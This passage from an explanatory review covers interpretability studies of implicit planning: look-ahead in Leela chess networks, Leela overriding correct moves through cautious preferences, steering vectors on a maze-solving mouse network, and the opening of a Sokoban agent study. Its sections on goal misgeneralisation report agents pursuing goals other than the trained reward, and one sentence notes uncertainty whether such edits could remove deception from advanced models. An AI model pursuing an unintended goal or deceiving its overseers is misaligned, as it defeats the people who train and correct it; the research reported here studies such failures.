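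Under a broad definition, such a network is still looking ahead, because information about a future move helps to determine the present one. It is unclear how general the mechanism is. A procedure that follows moves and assesses the results should work in unfamiliar positions, while stored patterns would work only in positions similar to those in training. Leela's piece-specific heads and the single pair of matrices used for all 22,500 puzzles suggest some generality, but every puzzle came from ordinary games. A better test would use positions unlike those in training, or chess with slightly changed rules.

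### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network to find out how far ahead the effects reach. He labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering the squares in order of first use. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

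Separating the puzzles by label showed large differences that the overall averages had hidden. L12H12 was the most important head in puzzles labelled 112, especially those that end in checkmate, and mattered less in the others. In puzzles labelled 122 or 123, no single head had a strong effect. In longer puzzles, a second head, L12H17, had a similar role and was more active when no checkmate was coming.

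The same kinds of differences appeared at the third and fifth moves, and less clearly at the seventh. The table uses letters for squares because the three moves can occur anywhere in a longer sequence.

| Landing squares of three successive moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent replies on the solver's square, and the solver then moves elsewhere | Strong |
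| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The solver's next move lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak |

Cruz takes this regularity as a sign that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances into the future. If he is right, the network is somewhat less likely to have memorised a separate pattern for every combination. There are exceptions, and L12H12 did not behave as he predicted in two of the groups of five-move puzzles.

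Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to "seven moves ahead". This counts both players' moves, starting with the one about to be played, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth. The evidence weakens with distance. Patching the fifth move's target had a noticeable effect in most groups, but the effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz thinks seven is probably the limit for this network.

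His probes could also decode the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The network may use the opponent's moves indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time misses, or it may not use them at all.

To look for signs of search, Cruz needed positions where the network's probability was split between two first moves, each with a predictable reply and follow-up. He found 609 among just over four million puzzles. When he patched the target square of the alternative line's first move, the main line's first move became more likely. Much of that effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one raises the rest. Patching the target square of the alternative line's third move was a more informative test, and it often had the same result. The network's preference for the alternative first move therefore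 depended partly on a later move in that line.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along two lines at once, although the four groups of puzzles Cruz reports on contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because L12H12 appeared to treat them independently, passing no information between them. The two moves may compete only when the network turns its final scores into probabilities. Cruz writes that he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. He also found that L12H12 carries information along the winning line in some puzzles where Leela prefers another move, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) deals with such overridden moves in the same network.

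### Breaking the computation into features

Patching a square or a head replaces all the information it carries. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the different pieces of that information. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network that also has 15 layers and treats each square as an item.

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so reading units one by one explains little. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for each part of every layer. The replacement for a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each square separately, computes

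z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where x is the input on one square and ŷ is an imitation of the original part's output. W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D are learned. The list z has 16,384 entries, called features, and TopK sets all but the 30 largest to zero. With so few active at once, each feature has a better chance of standing for one thing. A similar replacement breaks up the attention heads and also shows which squares each feature draws on.

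Lin and colleagues wrote a chess rule for each of a selection of features and counted how often the rule held when the feature was active. The rule for a feature that marks enemy knights held 100% of the time. The rules for more complex tactical features held from about 65% to 98% of the time, and many of those features were inactive in most of the positions that fitted the rule. Three chess players also rated how consistent features were, without knowing which kind each one was. On a scale of 1 to 5, feed-forward features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's original units 2.05.

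To trace a move, the researchers removed each active feature's contribution from the original network and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features and then tested which of them affected one another. They call the resulting diagram for that move a reasoning pathway.

One of these diagrams covers a puzzle with the same moves as the g6 example. A group of features for rook attacks was active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer linked them back to g6. Another feature on g6 represented Black's h-pawn guarding the square. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues inferred from coarser experiments on a different network and adds some detail about the chess concepts involved, but it comes from a single example.

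In the position Lin and colleagues analysed most closely, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. When they took a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook and copied its activation onto h7, as if a rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 instead raised it to 90.6%, and taking that pawn off the board had nearly the same effect. The g2 pawn seems irrelevant to the checkmate, so the analysis had found part of the reason the network blundered.

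Some of their interventions are harder to interpret. Blocking the bishop's information from reaching h7 in three attention features only reduced the checkmate's probability to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice each feature's contribution. Subtracting the contribution once already removes it, so subtracting it twice gives the network the opposite signal, which may not occur in normal play.

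The claim that the network reasons in parallel comes from comparing the pathways for its top two moves in a position. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It fell to 1.63% where the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% where both moves started from the same square. In the positions with a strong preference, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% for those on the other move's pathway.

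These figures fit what Cruz saw in L12H12, but part of the separation probably follows from the network's design. The network scores each move from its start and end squares, so features that influence different moves will tend to be on different squares. Separate pathways also don't amount to a search, because a search would have to use the result of one line when assessing another.

Rudin's objection to imitations also applies to the replacement layers. These layers account for more than 60% of the variation in each original part's output, with the lowest figures for attention in the middle layers. Because Lin and colleagues intervened in the original network, the effects they measured are real, but a pathway leaves out whatever the imitation failed to capture. BT4 solved 71% of a sample of mate-in-five puzzles from Lichess, whose solutions are nine moves long by Jenner's count. It doesn't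 need to compute all nine moves in advance, because it has to find only the next move each time.

### Playing strength and deeper layers

Researchers located L12H12 in one network at one level of skill. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested whether such a location changes with skill. He used Maia-3, a chess transformer from a separate project that imitates human players and has 23 million parameters and eight layers. Maia-3 takes a playing strength as an input, on the Elo scale that chess organisations use for ratings, so Litman could raise its level from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights.

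At each of 19 levels, he removed each attention head in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, giving each layer ℓ a weight m_ℓ equal to the total size of the changes caused by its heads:

centre of mass = Σ ℓ·m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

For knight moves that attack the king and queen together, the centre moved 0.88 of a layer deeper between the lowest and highest settings. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 of a layer. The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout, while two deeper heads became four to eight times more influential on the knight moves. A head's importance can thus depend on a single input, and an analysis done at one setting may not hold at another.

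A shift to deeper layers doesn't necessarily mean that the network is considering more distant moves, although Litman compares it with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead. Quiet moves and outright blunders also shifted deeper, though by less. Litman also measured how much further the solutions of ready-made puzzles shifted than the network's best alternative in the same position. For checkmates in one, two and three, the differences were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 of a layer, with overlapping margins of error. If the deeper layers were doing longer calculations, the longer checkmates should have shifted more.

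## When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solved. If the same mechanism operates in puzzles that Leela fails, finding it isn't enough to predict which move the network will play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek first studied how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer, in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025). Their autumn 2026 version, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, contains the strongest evidence that a correctly identified mechanism can be active while the network does something else.

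### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total of activations, and only the total after the last layer normally reaches the policy head, which scores the moves. The logit lens, a technique first used on language models, passes an earlier total to that last part of the network instead. Leela complicates this because it rescales the total after every addition. With the constant a at about 2.34, each layer turns the incoming activations h into h″ in two steps:

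h′ = Norm(a·h + Attention(h))

h″ = Norm(a·h′ + FeedForward(h′))

To read the preferred move after a given layer, the researchers set Attention and FeedForward to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. This gave them a probability for every legal move after each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. They chose not to train a separate decoder for each layer, because such decoders learn to reproduce the final output and would tend to hide any differences from it.

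Nobody trained the middle layers to choose moves, so these readings could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers ran a tournament in which each layer played its top choice. Play from layer 5 was rated 993, from layer 10 1082, from layer 13 1670, and from the full network 2268. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 a queen check and layer 12 a quiet rook move. The full network gave 88% probability to the winning knight sacrifice.

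The middle layers therefore produce weak but recognisable chess. A reading from layer 8 shows what the network would play if the later layers contributed nothing. It doesn't approximate the final decision, because the middle layers' ranking of the moves barely correlates with the final ranking.

### Forgotten puzzles

The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. That capture had a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output. The top choice in the output was a queen retreat to c8, at 37%. Stockfish rates every move except the capture as losing.

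To find more cases, they put the Lichess puzzles through much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept those in which Leela had dropped the right first move. Leela still had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it could finish the line once the first move was made for it. The search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, more than a third as many as the 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters.

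The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting value at some point in the line. The filters favour sacrifices, so a general set of 10,000 puzzles gives a better comparison. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead, although most of the solutions begin with a check or a capture.

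### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela fails

A right move at an intermediate layer doesn't have to come from look-ahead. In the example, the capture on f1 was already the top move after layer 0, at 46%, probably because the earliest layers tend to rank captures highly. The definition also accepts a correct choice at any intermediate layer, so each layer adds another chance for a weak policy to pick the right move by luck.

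*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* therefore repeats the earlier causal tests on the forgotten puzzles. Because the right move still has some probability in the output, an intervention that disrupts look-ahead should lower that probability further. Patching the third move's target square did lower it, most strongly in the middle and late layers, as in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, the effect exceeded the 95th percentile of the effects of patching a random square.

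In head L12H12, a single attention entry links the third move's target to the first move's. Cutting it lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the f1 example, the cut reduced the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Part of that gap comes from the puzzles themselves, since probes of a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

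These results establish that look-ahead is present and affects the output. It is harder to tell whether look-ahead put the right move on top in the first place. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them when they cut the L12H12 entry, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries together. Also cutting the corresponding entry in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%. They treat these rates as lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. Still, the right move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles even with both cuts, and simpler preferences may have been enough to put it there.

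### A preference for cautious moves

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the attention part of the last layer, so only the last feed-forward part is left to displace it. In the rest, the right move has already lost its lead by that point.

The researchers blame what they call "safety priors". Safety here means cautious chess: protecting one's king, limiting the opponent's threats and avoiding sacrifices. To measure this preference, they used Stockfish 8's scoring rules, as McGrath and colleagues had for AlphaZero, but they scored the moves that each layer favoured instead of training probes. For a concept c and a position s, the preference of layer ℓ is

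Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m)·(c(s_m) − c(s))

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and s_m is the position after that move. The sum is the average change in the concept if the layer chose the moves. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Their preference for attacking moves fell.

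This trend could exist without causing the failures, so the researchers tried to reverse it with a steering vector. Unlike the vectors that others used to steer a maze-solving network, this one comes from a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the final preference for a concept fastest:

h_new = h + α·n·v

The vector v is the gradient averaged over ordinary positions and all 64 squares, scaled to length 1. n is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and α sets the strength. A negative α reduces the concept's influence on the network.

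The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13, with α = −0.5. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela's solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that also appeared in the general set. Random vectors tuned in the same way helped much less.

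Steering may work by making Leela more aggressive rather than by restoring the forgotten solutions. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes Leela more aggressive should recover many of them. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the answer, where there was no solution to restore. The added vector is also a large disturbance, at half the length of a typical activation vector.

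The researchers tested part of this objection by measuring how well each of 31 concepts distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. This only moderately predicted how well steering with the concept worked. Three of the four safety concepts worked considerably better than the trend across the other 27 concepts predicted, while the fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better.

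In the forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, the right move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the last layer. The steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the override. Together, the tests make a preference for caution a likely main cause, though they don't establish that Leela had already found the solution to every recovered puzzle.

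Deleting the last layer would not fix the problem, because that layer raises the tournament rating by about 600 points. A bias against giving up the queen is sensible in most positions, but puzzle collections consist of exceptions.

### What search adds

To test whether the tree search that Leela's policy network learned to imitate also favors the quiet moves, the researchers ran that search, as used in training, on every forgotten puzzle. It visited the right move most often in 99.4% of them and gave it 93.1% of its visits on average. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the search would have given the network the right move to imitate. The failure therefore comes from what the network learned across other positions.

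Search succeeds because it evaluates the position after a move as well as the one before it. In the f1 example, Leela's value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the average rises from 21.6% to 75.6% after the right move. The low starting figure is consistent with the policy's mistake, because the value head learns to predict the results of the kind of play the network produces.

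In normal use, the engine repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found below the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this one, and c controls exploration. A low P delays the first visits to a good move. Once the search has visited it, a high Q can outweigh the low P.

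The researchers measured this delay by running the engine with the ordinary policy and with a policy read after layer 13. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Policy from the last layer | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
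| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Built-in structure had a measured benefit here. A search of 128 positions recovered more of the forgotten puzzles than steering did and kept more than 99.9% of the solved ones, without any diagnosis of the network's preferences. But search needs many evaluations where the policy network alone needs one, and the last layer increases that number in these puzzles. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search failed, the value head had wrongly rated the position after the right move as losing, so the planner still depends on a learned value estimate that nobody has explained.

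### Two readings of the override

If an analyst found the look-ahead mechanism, decoded the third move of a winning line, and predicted that Leela would play the first, the prediction would be wrong in thousands of these puzzles. Cruz had already noticed some such cases, and the forgotten puzzles show how common they can be. An explicit planner has a rule that connects its search to its action, such as playing the most visited move, but nothing in the policy network's design requires its output to follow the line it has represented.

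A defender of post-hoc interpretability can reply that the analyst stopped too early. The look-ahead mechanism is one part of the network, and predicting a move requires knowing how the other parts respond to it. Further analysis of the same network found the override, traced most of it to one component and reversed many of its effects. From puzzle scores alone, an analyst would have learned only that Leela fails some tactics. This is a persuasive defence of the method, but it makes the job much larger, because after finding a mechanism the analyst must also look for anything that might override it.

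That work is unfinished even for Leela. The researchers acknowledge that they can't describe how the network implements its preference for caution. Their analysis uses Stockfish's scoring rules as a proxy for whatever Leela represents, and applies them only one move ahead. They also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they examined, which had different sizes and training histories, but they ran the causal tests on only one network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites similar overrides in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but is missing from the output. The chess experiments can't show whether those overrides have the same cause.

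## Steering a maze-solving network

Leela's preference for caution helps in most positions but fails in a minority. Other agents learn habits that send them to the wrong place once their surroundings change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. Getting stuck or moving at random is instead a failure of capability.

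Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using two probabilities for a sequence of moves, τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over policies that need not have a goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that headed for the goal's old location, and 7% to one that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

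An agent's behaviour alone can leave its goal unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's own estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. Its actions therefore suggested one wrong goal, moving right, while its reward estimate suggested another, reaching the wall.

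Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks to control a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. They confined the cheese to a region in the top-right corner, which ranged from a single square to most of the maze. When the cheese was always in the corner square, the network learned to go there and ignored cheese anywhere else. Larger regions helped, but the networks still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly.

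### When the mouse goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each direction or staying put. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path leads to any square. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top-right corner.

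The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region, so this network doesn't simply run to the corner. In the other mazes it usually went towards the corner, although it sometimes stopped before reaching either.

Mini and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict from the maze layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three distances had stable effects: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those same two points. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. Together, the three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

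The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse has to walk through corridors, so only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, but the evidence for this is thin. Straight-line distance and step distance from the decision square are strongly correlated, and dropping straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In several of the sister networks, straight-line distance had no effect, and in one it had the opposite effect. The cheese's distance from the corner matters much more, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

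A commenter on the group's online post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), pointed out that going to the 5×5 region would not have been enough during training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese inside it. On this view, the network learned several goals rather than a single wrong one, and the situation determines how strongly each goal affects the mouse. The statistics fit this account, but they would also fit a single rule for weighing distances, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

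### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out roughly like the image. A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the group moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They identified eleven channels by eye that behaved this way.

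To test whether these channels affect behaviour by carrying the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues patched in activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

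A second measure was less favourable. In 30 mazes, the group averaged the change in the action probabilities over every open square.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Cheese location makes a difference only in the first row, as the hypothesis requires. But most of the change in that row also occurs when the cheese stays put, so the channels must carry other information that affects behaviour. Mini and colleagues say the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind. The average also doesn't show whether a few important squares changed a lot or many changed slightly.

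### Moving the target

If channel 55 encodes the cheese's location, editing it to encode a false location should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze, set the single activation at that grid position in the channel to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

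They measured the effect with a normalised path probability:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the policy takes the correct step from the i-th square. P is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a path doesn't score lower just because it is long. P averaged 0.647 over all open squares of 13×13 mazes when the group edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

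The group didn't measure how often the mouse reached the target, so these figures are not success rates. If P is 0.647 on a ten-step path, the mouse has only about a 1.3% chance of taking all ten steps without a detour. Its chance of arriving eventually is higher, because it can recover from a wrong move. A commenter on the online post asked how often the edits would work in the largest mazes. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed 50% for targets in the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, but said he hadn't run the numbers.

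The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route between the start and the top-right corner, but at every distance they made the mouse more likely to take the path to the target than in the unedited network. Mini and colleagues had removed the cheese from these mazes to reduce noise, so the averages don't show how often an edit can override real cheese. Real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore also detect and pursue cheese in ways that the eleven channels don't cover.

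### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The group's other method requires no knowledge of individual channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

A stands for the 32,768 activations in the layer that contains the cheese channels. The researchers subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every later step in that maze.

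Suppose the layer has only two activations. At the start they are (2, 5) with cheese and (1, 1) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 4). Subtracting it at the start gives (1, 1), as if there were no cheese. A few squares later, the activations are (3, 6), and subtraction gives (2, 2). Without the cheese, they might be (2, 3) at that square. The method therefore works only if the cheese contributes about the same amount wherever the mouse stands, and the network's design doesn't guarantee that.

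In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect. In some mazes, but not all, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it did when the cheese was deleted from the image. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. Grietzer suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one particular place, so a stronger signal would add little if the network already detects the cheese.

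His explanation predicts that a cheese vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues found that the vector transfers to other mazes, but only when the cheese is within about two tiles of its original position. They estimated that limit by looking at examples rather than by measuring a success rate. A vector for cheese in one corner doesn't work for cheese in the opposite corner, so it can hardly represent a general desire for cheese.

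Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, describes a second vector. In many mazes, walls block the extreme top-right corner, and the group had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more often when it can get closer to that corner. Turner opened a path to the corner, leaving the cheese alone, and subtracted:

v_top-right = A(maze with a path to the corner) − A(original maze)

Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, although a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. It usually had little effect in small mazes, and at 20 times the normal strength it ruined the policy. Subtracting it didn't make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner writes that he doesn't know why. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both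 effects.

Turner had looked for other vectors two months earlier and found none, so the two that worked come from a longer list of attempts. He also predicted that the cheese vector would work on at least half of the sister networks, then tested it on them. It worked on nearly all the networks that ever left their route for cheese, though less cleanly on one trained with cheese in the top-right 14×14 squares. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, but the networks all share a design and a task, and Turner judged success by eye.

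### Beliefs, goals and what remains after an edit

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representations of a goal. A commenter on the online post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he means any part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place and normally follows the cheese, a definition that includes channel 55. The distinction still matters in practice, because editing a belief can change where an agent goes without changing what it wants. A person given a false memory of where their keys are will walk to the wrong drawer, still wanting the keys. Such an edit redirects an agent only while the link from belief to action is simple, and the commenter expected that link to become unpredictable in agents that make complicated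 plans.

The evidence favours the belief reading for most of these edits. The cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and it is tied to a location. The top-right vector is harder to explain as a belief, because it draws the mouse towards the corner in mazes where walls block the way. But it also comes from a change in the network's input.

On either reading, the network could also represent the goal outside the edited activations. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a post by a different researcher, examines the last convolutional layer, where some channels correspond to directions. High values in channel 121 go with a move up. When the cheese was in its training region and the channel's values were high, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases with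 high values, but usually didn't find the cheese. With cheese in the bottom-right corner, altering this channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. Yet when the researcher set 16 apparently important channels to zero in one maze, the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Zero is an abnormal value for some of those channels, which weakens the test, but the result agrees with Mini and colleagues' conclusion that goal information in this network is redundant and spread out.

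Because of this redundancy, a direction can be one of several influences on behaviour, and other parts of the network may determine what the agent does in untested mazes.

A successful edit also doesn't make the agent safe. When the group subtracted the cheese vector, the other influences on the mouse's behaviour remained, and it usually headed for the top-right region instead. This is the behaviour that made the network an example of goal misgeneralisation. An engineer who removed an unwanted goal from a more capable agent would need to know what the agent would pursue next, and the edit doesn't show that. In the online post, the group considers whether a similar subtraction could remove deception from an advanced model, and says it probably couldn't, but doesn't rule it out.

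### Later work on steering policies

Few researchers have repeated the maze experiments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the cheese task with a simpler maze generator, but it studied how to train agents, not how to steer them. Most recent work on steering reinforcement-learning policies uses other tasks, with mixed results.

The maze group could build a cheese vector because cheese is visible, so they could add or remove the cheese. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tried to steer a preference between two routes to the same goal, which isn't visible. Their agent took the upper route with probability 0.43. They computed a steering vector the usual way, by subtracting the average activations on one route from those on the other. With the vector added, the probability was 0.41.

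The reason is simple. At the fork, the agent receives the same observation whichever way it is about to go. Its activations are therefore identical, and their difference is zero. The activations differ only after the agent has chosen, so the average difference reflects where the agent ended up and not what made it go there. Poupart and colleagues instead compute

v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a|o)

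The gradient ∇ₕ log π(a|o) is the direction to shift the activations h to make action a more likely, given observation o. G is a score for what followed the action, high if the agent took the preferred route, and b is a baseline score. Adding this vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, close to the 0.86 reached by retraining the weights. Like the vector that steered Leela away from cautious moves, this one comes from gradients.

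Poupart and colleagues also steered a chess network that imitates human players rated around 1500. They built separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles for each. On new puzzles, the gain from each vector corresponds to making the right move about 1.5 times as likely. Adding all three raised this to about 2.2 times. They see this as evidence that compatible objectives reinforce one another. It also suggests that the vectors aren't specific to their themes, since for at least one theme, the vectors built for the other themes must have helped.

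Several groups have tried steering on robots. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers computed how reinforcement learning had shifted the policy's activations, then added those shifts to the pre-training-run version of the policy, which had not yet had reinforcement learning. At the best of four strengths, this recovered between 50% and 89.5% of the improvement, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, the success rate rose from 82.8% to 88.2% at half strength and fell to 73.2% at double strength. The method needs a policy that has already had the training, so it is more useful for explaining what training changed than for controlling a new agent.

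*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a second learned policy, which adjusts selected features of the robots' controller at every step. The edit can then adapt to the situation, but the second policy also needs to be explained.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a failed attempt to steer a robot. Researchers told the robot to approach some chips and tried to steer it towards the red or yellow ones by adding directions associated with those colours. The results overlapped with those from random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The experiment had only ten runs per condition, so it could have missed a small effect.

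## Reading a Sokoban agent's plan from its weights

The maze experiments showed that researchers can change where an agent goes without knowing how it works out a route. For one agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers now also know much about how it plans. They have found its plan in its activations, changed the plan, and traced several of the planning steps to particular weights. This is probably the most complete account so far of an implicit planner.

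### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments mostly have four boxes and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, an agent for puzzles such as Sokoban. It has no explicit world model and no search procedure. The version that later researchers studied has three layers with 32 channels each, laid out like the board. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next. Before each action, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

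Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new levels, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra time to think. The DRC agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, more than any of the specialised planning architectures they compared it with. To test the effect of thinking time, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times each, the solve rate rose by about 5%. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the gain must come from the extra computation.

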